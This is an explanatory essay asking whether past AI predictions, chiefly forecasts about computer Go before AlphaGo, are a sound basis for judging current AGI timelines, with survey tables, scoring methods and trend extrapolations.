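# Whether past predictions about AI, such as those made before AlphaGo, are a valid basis for judging current AGI timelines

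## What is the argument from past AI forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called AGI timelines, range from next year to the end of the century. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, so people often judge forecasters by how earlier predictions about AI turned out.

The usual example is the board game Go. It is commonly said that experts thought a program able to beat the best human players was decades away. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Some people conclude that there is no reason to believe experts who say AGI is fifty or a hundred years away. Others distrust predictions of AGI in 2028, because researchers have promised humanlike machines since the 1950s and have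 not built them.

Each of these questions skips over several steps, and the steps are where the trouble lies.

### Three arguments

The argument from Go, (a), runs:

1. Before 2016, experts put victory over a top Go professional a decade or more away.
2. AlphaGo won in 2016, so the experts were too late: the event came before their date.
3. The people who now put AGI fifty to a hundred years away are those same experts, or people who forecast the way they did.
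4. Forecasters who were too late about one AI achievement tend to be too late about others, AGI included.
5. Therefore AGI will probably come sooner than they say.

The argument from broken promises, (b), runs:

1. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted human-level AI within a few years or decades.
2. Many of those dates have passed without AGI, so the predictions were too early.
3. The people who now expect AGI within a few years reason as those researchers did.
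4. Forecasters who were too early about AGI before tend to be too early about it again.
5. Therefore AGI will probably come later than they say.

And the argument from general unreliability, (c):

1. Experts were too late about Go and too early about AGI.
2. Nobody could have told beforehand which way they would err, or by how much.
3. A date whose error could go either way, by an unknown amount, tells nothing about when the event will come.
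4. Therefore the dates that experts give for AGI carry no information.

Arguments (a) and (b) have the same form. Some past forecasters erred in a known direction, and today's forecasters resemble them, so today's forecasters err in that direction too and their dates should be adjusted to compensate. Applied to the Go forecasts, this reasoning implies that AGI will arrive sooner than forecasters now expect, but applied to seventy years of AGI predictions, it implies that AGI will arrive later. The form of the argument doesn't determine which history to use.

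Both conclusions could be true. If AGI arrives in 2055, it will come earlier than a forecast of 2100 and later than a forecast of 2028. The arguments conflict when people apply both to the same date. For instance, respondents to the latest large survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Under (a), that date should move earlier because AI experts' forecasts for Go were too late, but under (b), it should move later because predictions of humanlike machines have been too early.

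The same form of argument can also start from accurate past forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, says that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, made predictions in 2021 that proved right, and treats this as a reason to heed his current ones. That inference needs the same kind of support as (a) and (b).

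The argument first needs evidence of who said what about Go, and of whether the AGI predictions people remember are typical of the ones people made. This evidence can suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people pick or remember cases because of how they turned out. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, is a useful example for (b). By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four of them as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five forecasts are very few, and the site collects the loudest predictions about AI, which are a poor sample of what forecasters in general believe.

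The third premise of both (a) and (b) is that present forecasters resemble past ones. But "the experts" may belong to different camps, and an error by one camp does not count against another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided on timelines, with academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

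The fourth premise, that errors carry over from one kind of forecast to another, is the one people most often leave unstated. AGI lacks the fixed rules and undisputed winner of Go, so forecasters who predict dates that are too late for milestones like Go may or may not do the same for AGI.

The first premise of argument (c) supports it less than it seems to, because forecasts can err in both directions and still be useful. A weather forecaster who misses tomorrow's temperature by two degrees, sometimes high and sometimes low, is very useful, but one who misses by twenty is not. The usefulness of AI forecasts likewise depends on how large their errors are compared with the range of dates in dispute, and on whether some simpler method would have done better.

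Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, raised this doubt about their own survey of AI researchers. They cited a long study in which political experts predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, and granted that scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict. They were still somewhat optimistic because long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, and because the average of many people's predictions is usually more accurate than a randomly chosen person's prediction. These reasons don't show that AI researchers can predict when AGI will arrive, but they do show that the second premise of (c) needs testing against a record.

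### What a forecast states, and how to score it

A serious AGI timeline assigns probabilities to a range of years, and the single date that newspapers quote is usually the median. One person's median is the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A group's median can be either the middle one of its members' dates or the year by which their average probability of AGI having arrived reaches 50%.

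Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 55% and 5%. The average is 50%, so the group's even-odds date is 2040. But two of the three have even-odds dates before 2040, so the median of their individual dates is earlier.

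A forecaster who gives a median date for an event thinks it is equally likely to happen before or after that date. If someone gives such dates for twenty separate events and judges well, about ten of the events should happen before their dates and about ten after. A single miss in either direction is therefore not a sign of incompetence.

The general version of this idea is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

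The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 50% and 10%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, so the score is (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.10. This is better than the 0.25 that a person who always says 50% would score whatever happened. If the forecaster had swapped the first and last probabilities, the same outcomes would have given a score of (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.64) / 3, or about 0.57.

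Squared-error scoring works badly for AGI forecasts because so few have come due. Respondents to a 2016 survey jointly gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years, by 2025. No such machines existed in 2025, so the forecast's squared error is 0.01. A forecast of 90% would have had a squared error of 0.81. Someone who said "not for a century", with no reasons, would have scored better than either. Until AGI arrives, this method will favor people who predict it is far away, whether or not they know anything about it.

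### What forecasters say now

The 2016 survey was the first in a series that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run among researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Respondents forecast when AI will reach two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

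The fourth round came out in September 2026, though its answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving is now 2042. It was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The equivalent year for full automation is 2098. The survey team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, and warns that the sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies.

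That 56-year gap between the two dates is odd. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do, and Grace and colleagues called the two questions logically similar when they first found such a gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The 2017 wording does not support this explanation, because it is about when someone *could* build the machines, not whether employers adopt them. The team behind the fourth survey says the reason for the gap is unclear.

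A second panel gives later dates for a target that looks easier than HLMI because it excludes physical work. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments of short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The article defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines it differently, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

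The institute's dates are also conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI is therefore about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so their unconditional median falls between those years, later than the 2050 that headlines would report.

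Forecasts from outside the surveys tend to be much earlier. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities on questions with written criteria, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. Sarma and colleagues write in a RAND report that estimates of this kind have moved from fifty years away to five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. They add that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers checked it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

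When people speak of short timelines, they often mean those of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Its updates focus on a narrower event than AGI, the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. In August 2026, in its first update since April, the group described its timelines as slightly shorter. By November it had published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI research and so produces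 better AI, and it is distinct from both AGI and an Automated Coder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles far shorter tasks than such forecasts imply.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these researchers, 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer was three to five years. The poll is small, and its definition is much less demanding than that of HLMI.

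| Forecast | Target | Even-odds date | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | Wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (middle answer) | 3–5 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | Weaker and stronger AGI | about 2030 | about 4 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 8 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | HLMI | 2042 | 16 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |
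| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Full automation of labour | 2098 | 72 |

Definitions explain part of this spread but cannot explain all of it, because the survey's researchers predict HLMI, which includes physical work, eight years earlier than the institute's experts predict non-physical work alone.

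Only one row of the table, full automation of labour, falls between 2076 and 2126 (50 to 100 years from 2026). By the same multiplication as before, the institute's experts put about 40% on AGI arriving after 2065 or not at all, though their central forecast is earlier than that. Such long forecasts were easier to find in 2016. North American researchers then put HLMI 74 years away, compared with 30 years for Asian researchers. They answered in May and June, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol.

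## What was predicted about computer Go, and could the date have been foreseen?

Some experts did put victory at Go a decade or more away, as the argument from Go assumes, but others named dates close to the right one. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field as a whole before the match with Lee Sedol. Brundage (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match, that he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go. The 2016 survey of AI researchers came too late to fill this gap. The surviving predictions are scattered remarks to journalists, posts to mailing lists, a show of hands and a few calculations.

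### Why Go resisted the methods that won at chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A chess program builds a tree of its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It then scores the positions at the ends of the tree, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method failed for Go. A chess player has roughly 40 moves to choose from, while a Go player can have more than 250, and the game is much longer, so the tree quickly becomes too large for a computer to search. And no simple sum gives the value of a Go position, because a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive.

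Monte Carlo tree search gets round the scoring problem by simulating games to the end. After each candidate move, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. If random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, A is probably the better move. The program then runs more simulations on the promising moves, exploring those lines more deeply. Researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods to Go around 2005, and within a few years the best programs had improved from poor to strong amateur play.

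AlphaGo added deep neural networks, which learn from examples. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, one network learned from more than 30 million moves in games between human experts, and AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself. The networks learned which moves were worth considering and how likely each position was to lead to a win, so the tree search no longer depended on random play alone. Brundage notes that AlphaGo outperformed every existing program even with its tree search switched off.

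Any of three AlphaGo victories could count as the moment when computers overtook people at Go. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 between 5 and 9 October 2015, which Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as the first time a program had beaten a professional. It beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as a reasonable date for play at the top human level. Most of the old forecasts concern the best human players, so the errors below are measured from the win over Lee Sedol. If they were measured from the match with Ke Jie, the forecasts that were too late would be off by about a year less.

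### Who expected what

The longest forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast who did not work in AI. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, Hut told a New York Times writer that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". After Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, Hut told the same writer, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," in an article that Deccan Herald republished.

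Some people closer to the subject expected success too early. Also in 1997, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when a program would reach 1 dan, a strong amateur rank, and when one would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about 1 dan, found their guesses so optimistic that he offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook took the bet for $1,000. According to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), Tromp won the money in 2010 by beating a program four games to none. He lost a second match three games to one in January 2012, to a program called Zen, about a year after Cook's deadline.

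David Levy had worked on computer games for most of his adult life, and his chess forecasts had mostly come true, but his Go forecast was off by 19 years. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, published a month before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, he wrote that he had long told "anyone who would listen" that a program would reach world champion level in "2035 or thereabouts". His main reason was that strong Go players talk of one side having "better shape" but cannot explain what they mean, and he did not see how programmers could give a machine knowledge that no expert could put into words. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from the moves themselves. Levy, however, blamed his error on failing to foresee that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis would decide to take up Go.

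A show of hands in June 2012 is harder to interpret. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, was holding a conference for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to appear. During one panel, the moderator asked the audience when computers would beat people at Go, starting at ninety years and coming down ten years at a time. Some people raised their hands at fifty years and a fair number at ten. When he asked who expected it in less than ten, only one man responded, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

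The vote is weaker evidence about experts than it looks. The moderator probably meant "within ninety years", but some people seem to have understood "about ninety years from now". A person who expected the win in eight years could have raised a hand at ten and lowered it at "less than ten". Many people never raised a hand, and it isn't known how many of the voters worked on AI or had followed computer Go. The audience had also just heard Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, warn that such forecasts tend to be too optimistic. They were still too pessimistic, but nobody can calculate a median date from the vote.

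The best support for the premise is a forecast by Rémi Coulom, who pioneered Monte Carlo tree search and wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs. He said he expected the win to take about another decade in a Wired article that American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) dates to 12 May 2014. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that if programs kept improving at their recent rate, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". Schaeffer and colleagues, whose group had built the strong program Fuego, wrote in July 2014 that their programs would "eventually" play as well as human grand masters, but gave no date.

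Several other specialists expected it sooner. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. The date was right, but his argument for it was mostly wrong. Hsu expected a chess-style search, with some clever pruning of the tree, to succeed once hardware could examine more than 100 trillion positions a second. He complained that all the leading Go programmers belittled brute force, but they were right about that. Judging his forecast by the date alone would lead someone to trust a method that did not produce the result.

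In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would surpass the best humans in four years, one year too early. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage reported that answer only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance. Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College, who informally polled Go programmers some time after August 2008, thought ten years was "intuitively reasonable", although he had calculated 32.

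| Date | Forecaster | Expertise | Claim | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Astrophysicist, Go enthusiast | Perhaps a hundred years, or longer | 81 years too late, or more |
| 1990s onwards | David Levy | Computer games | 2035 or thereabouts | 19 years too late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Builder of Deep Blue | Possible within 10 years | None, inside the limit |
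| 2008 or soon after | Bob Hearn | Computer scientist | 10 years by intuition, 32 by calculation | About 2 and 24 years too late |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Go programmer | 4 years | 1 year too early |
| June 2012 | Turing centenary audience | Computer scientists, specialities unknown | 10 years or more, for all but one voter | 6 years too late or more, if voters understood the question |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Author of Crazy Stone | About 10 years | 8 years too late |
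| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | About a decade, at the recent rate | 8 years too late |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | Builders of Fuego | "Eventually" | No date to score |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Game-playing AI | 5 years at most | None, inside the limit |

The premise is therefore true of Coulom and Levy and false of Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling. Nobody can say which group was more typical, because selection bias affects the whole list. Journalists wanted people who had been badly wrong, to show how far AI had come, while Brundage wanted people who had been nearly right, to argue that the surprise was exaggerated. He calls the claim that victory was a long way off "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls", but his own two examples are open to the same criticism.

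### What forecasters could see by the end of 2015

Public evidence of a faster way to reach strong play had been building for about a year before AlphaGo's first win. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on games by professionals. Without searching ahead, it won 86% of its games against GNU Go, an older program that relied on search. The Chessprogramming wiki lists this result and an MIT Technology Review headline from the same month, in which neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players".

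DeepMind's interest in Go was also public. In February 2015, members of a Go forum discussed a talk by Hassabis. One member, who had taught Hassabis the game at Cambridge, had heard that the company's program was already about as strong as he was. Another member, Uberdude (2015), linked to a paper by several DeepMind researchers on neural networks for Go. A forecaster who read that thread had good reason to predict an earlier date, but most people who gave forecasts to newspapers had done so long before the thread appeared.

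The clearest numerical forecast from this period comes from Metaculus, which opened Adrian's question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. When it closed on 1 March 2016, the 131 forecasters jointly gave AI a 90% chance of beating a Go professional that year, which it did.

Most of that 90% probably reflected news rather than foresight. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, Fan Hui, behind closed doors in October. DeepMind's Aja Huang announced the win on 27 January in a message to the computer Go mailing list (Huang (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). The question, which a win over any ranked professional would settle, stayed open for nearly five more weeks. Forecasters then knew that a program had beaten the European champion by five games to none and would play Lee Sedol in March.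 One person who later discussed the record described a jump from about 20% to 90%.

The December figure of 20% was defensible because the question covered only one calendar year. Someone certain that the win would come in one of the five years from 2016 to 2020, but with no idea which, would also have said 20%. The low starting number therefore doesn't show that forecasters thought the win was far away.

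Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent than Fan Hui. Two specialists, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, wrongly told Scientific American that Lee would beat AlphaGo. Forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, and those on Good Judgment Open, a similar site, gave it 65% on the day before the first game. One match is weak evidence that crowds predict better than specialists, but the two programmers had built Go programs for years and still underrated AlphaGo after reading about its results.

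People already remember these odds differently. Years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, citing this as an example of how badly they handle AI. Another participant in the discussion looked up the two sites and found the figures above. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and neither site's total separates them from other forecasters. He may be right about that group, but the surviving crowd forecasts favoured AlphaGo, and a reader who heard only his recollection would think forecasters had favoured Lee.

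### Extending the trend

Computer Go also had a measured record of progress that anyone could extrapolate. Amateur Go players hold ranks called dan, with higher numbers for stronger players. A player one rank weaker than an opponent needs roughly one extra stone on the board at the start to make the game even. KGS, an online server, ranks people and programs on the same scale. According to the blog post about Tromp's bet, Zen ranked 1 dan there in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

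That is four ranks in three years, but progress was slower over a longer period. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, later the first author of the 2016 survey of AI researchers, used Zen's monthly ratings to put its progress at close to one dan a year. Grace also found that Go programs in general had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Progress varied from year to year. In a contest where programs played strong teenagers for prizes, the smallest handicap with which a program won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but during another period it stayed the same for three years.

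The extrapolation needs only one more number, the gap between Zen and the best human players:

crossing year = 2012 + (ranks still to gain) ÷ (ranks gained per year)

If the gap was just under five ranks and programs gained one a year, the crossing would come just before 2017. That is very close to the actual date, but the estimate has a serious weakness because the person who judged the size of the gap did so in a discussion after AlphaGo, when he already knew the date. He allowed for an error of one or two stones, so the gap could have been three to seven ranks, which gives dates from 2015 to 2019.

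People in 2012 did not agree about the gap. In the comments under *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, one reader argued that Zen's 5 dan on the server was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments, because programs make fewer blunders than people in fast games. The post's writer at first disagreed, then accepted the figure as reasonable. Adding two ranks to the gap would have moved the projected crossing to about 2019. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a thread on another forum, one player guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away and considered this a bold forecast.

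Bostrom's forecast uses the same method. He also assumed that programs would improve by about one dan a year, and he arrived at about 2024. That date implies a gap of about ten ranks in 2014, whereas the later estimate was fewer than five ranks in 2012. Since both forecasts use the same rate, the seven years between their dates come from the two-year difference in starting point and the different estimates of the remaining gap.

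That distance would have been easy to overestimate, because professionals have a separate scale, running up to 9 dan, with much smaller steps than the amateur scale. Counting each professional rank as a full stone would have placed the best humans far above their true position. Bostrom gave the rate and the result but not the gap, so we can only guess whether he made this mistake.

Handicap games can measure the gap between programs and top professionals without using ranks. A program that needs eight extra stones to play evenly against a top professional is about eight stones weaker. Four such results survive, and each gives a date when programs would catch up if they gained one stone a year.

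| When | Result | Stones still to gain | Even game at one stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with nine stones, and Kim expected a hard game at eight | about 8 | 2016 |
| March 2012 | Zen beat one of the world's best players with four stones | about 4 | 2016 |
| By July 2014 | Crazy Stone beat a top professional with four stones | about 4 | 2018 |
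| 2016, after AlphaGo's wins | Zen beat a 6-dan professional with two stones | about 2 | 2018 |

These estimates rest on single games played on different hardware against opponents of different strength, so they are not reliable to the year. They do agree with the estimate from Zen's ranks, though, and anyone who knew how fast programs had been improving could have made the first one in 2008, eight years before the event.

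Hearn knew about that first result and still calculated 32 years. One of MoGo's programmers had told the audience that doubling the computing power let the program beat its old version 63% of the time. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a full stone needed two doublings. Two doublings take about four years at the pace of Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips. Eight stones at four years each gives 32 years, or about 2040.

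The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is 24 years too late because it accounts only for hardware. Hearn noticed the omission and thought better algorithms might take off "maybe a decade". Others on the mailing list expected algorithms to help more, and one put the total closer to ten years than 32. The historical rate of one stone a year already included improvements in both hardware and software. Extrapolating from the same match in the same month therefore gives 2016 or 2040, depending on whether one extends that rate or hardware growth alone.

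Progress also slowed after 2012. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the dramatic gains from Monte Carlo methods had given way to slower ones. The table above shows why they thought so, because the best programs still needed about four stones, as Zen had two years earlier. A forecaster who halved the rate in mid-2014 to one stone every two years would have expected four stones to take eight years, with the crossing in 2022. On that basis, Coulom's estimate of a decade was a fair reading of recent data by someone who worked with them daily.

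The slowdown ended with neural networks, at DeepMind and elsewhere. Brundage reports that a program built by one or two people at Facebook rose two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly held 7 dan in January 2016.

Someone who extended the long trend in 2012 could have predicted a range of about 2015 to 2022, centred near 2017, but not the exact year. In 2014, shortly before the milestone was reached, a sensible forecaster would have moved the date later. Yamashita did the calculation in advance and came within a year, but people remember him because he was close. Others may have done the same calculation assuming a different gap and got 2024.

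### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Scientific American reported that many had expected a champion to hold out for at least another decade. Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". After Lee Sedol's defeat, a second Scientific American article, *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, described AlphaGo's rise as "coming out of nowhere" and contrasted it with the ten years of work on Deep Blue.

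Brundage replies that these comparisons set a very large project beside very small ones. Grace had found in 2013 that individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most Go programs. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including some who were already experts in computer Go, and trained the program on a large collection of games from KGS. The difference in hardware was even larger. Brundage could find no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 ordinary processors, though Facebook's used 64 graphics chips, which run neural networks efficiently. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips.

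DeepMind's tests show how much hardware mattered. They rated versions of AlphaGo on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. The weakest version scored around 2200 and the strongest well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. Brundage estimated that the version with the least hardware, which ran on 48 processors and one graphics chip, was at best slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

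Going from 48 processors to 1,920 is a fortyfold increase, or a little over five doublings. At one doubling every two years, this gave DeepMind the equivalent of more than ten years of hardware growth, which helps explain why the result looked ten years early. But hardware is only part of what makes a program stronger. At Hearn's figure of half a stone per doubling, five doublings add between two and three stones, which programs had been gaining in two or three years. This is only a rough estimate, because it leaves out the graphics chips and assumes that AlphaGo gained as much from extra hardware as MoGo did.

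The record of ordinary programs points to a similar lead. Some time after AlphaGo's win, Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional, and called it a first for a program on general sale. Zen was then about two stones weaker than a professional who was himself weaker than Lee Sedol. If it improved by one stone a year, it would have needed two more years to match that professional and perhaps three to reach the very top, which makes AlphaGo's lead real but far less than ten years. Brundage concedes that, judging by reported performance, AlphaGo may have come "a few years ahead of schedule".

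He also suggests that AlphaGo may not have beaten the trend once the trend is adjusted for hardware, data and effort. But if critics can adjust a trend after seeing the result, very little will ever count as ahead of it. A forecaster in 2014 did not know that a company with Google's money would put so many people and machines on Go within a year. Hardware also can't explain everything, since AlphaGo's networks outplayed the older programs without any search. Schaeffer, who had spent years on the problem, called the design "a huge leap forward".

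Still, forecasters could have made part of that adjustment in advance. Brundage reports that about a year before the Fan Hui result, specialists at a gathering on AI in games generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. Coulom and Bostrom were in effect forecasting what would happen if small teams carried on as before, and Levy admitted that he had never considered who might join in. To get the year right, a forecaster had to predict both how the programs would improve and DeepMind's decision to spend the money, and the KGS ranks gave information only about the programs.

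## Are the people who were wrong about Go the people who now put AGI fifty to a hundred years away?

There is no clear known example of a person who both predicted that computers would take longer to master Go than they did and now puts AGI fifty to a hundred years away. The people best known for that mistake about Go gave no date for AGI at the time, and the best-known researchers with long AGI timelines have no known failed Go forecasts. Nick Bostrom comes closest to belonging to both groups, but he is only a partial match.

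### From the Go forecasters to AGI

Four people stand out for expecting computers to master Go much later than they did. Piet Hut, who predicted it would take a hundred years or more, called AlphaGo's win "really stunning" in the article that Deccan Herald republished, but gave no AGI date there. David Levy explained his forecast of 2035 in HuffPost UK without mentioning AGI. Rémi Coulom's forecast of ten years and Ken Thompson's warning to the Turing centenary audience were only about Go. Any of the four may have discussed AGI elsewhere, so we can't rule out that they have long timelines. But anyone who cites their errors as evidence against a forecast of AGI in 2090 first has to show that the four share that forecast or resemble the people who do.

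Their Go forecasts did commit them to something about AGI. Any AGI could play Go, so AGI can't arrive before a program that plays Go at the top level. For any year *t*, a consistent forecaster must therefore accept that

P(AGI by *t*) ≤ P(top-level Go by *t*)

and must put even odds on AGI no earlier than even odds on Go. If Hut meant a hundred years as his even-odds date, he had to expect AGI in 2097 or later. Levy had to put it at 2035 or later, and Coulom at 2024 or later. AlphaGo removed that constraint in 2016. Hut may then have moved his AGI date forward by decades, or he may have kept it for other reasons. If he moved it, he is no longer the forecaster whom the argument from Go describes.

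The writer who interviewed Hut said in 1997 that victory over a Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", but withdrew the claim in a 2016 article. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in that article, supported the withdrawal on the grounds that AlphaGo could not generalise even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. A person can therefore admit a mistake about Go without changing their AGI date, by deciding that Go needed less intelligence than they had thought.

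### From the AGI forecasters to Go

A well-known set of long AGI timelines comes from *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews. Ford asked 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of existing. Five declined to guess. The other eighteen gave dates from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093. Ten of the dates were fifty to a hundred years away, and four were further off.

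Most of the eighteen wanted to stay anonymous, and only Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Rodney Brooks (2200) put their names to a date in Ford's list. Nobody can check the other sixteen dates against what those people had said about Go. The group included Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, so it wasn't made up entirely of people the program had embarrassed. It also included Bostrom, whose 2014 forecast for Go was about eight years too late, but Ford's list doesn't show whether he gave a date for AGI or, if he did, whether it was one of the early ones.

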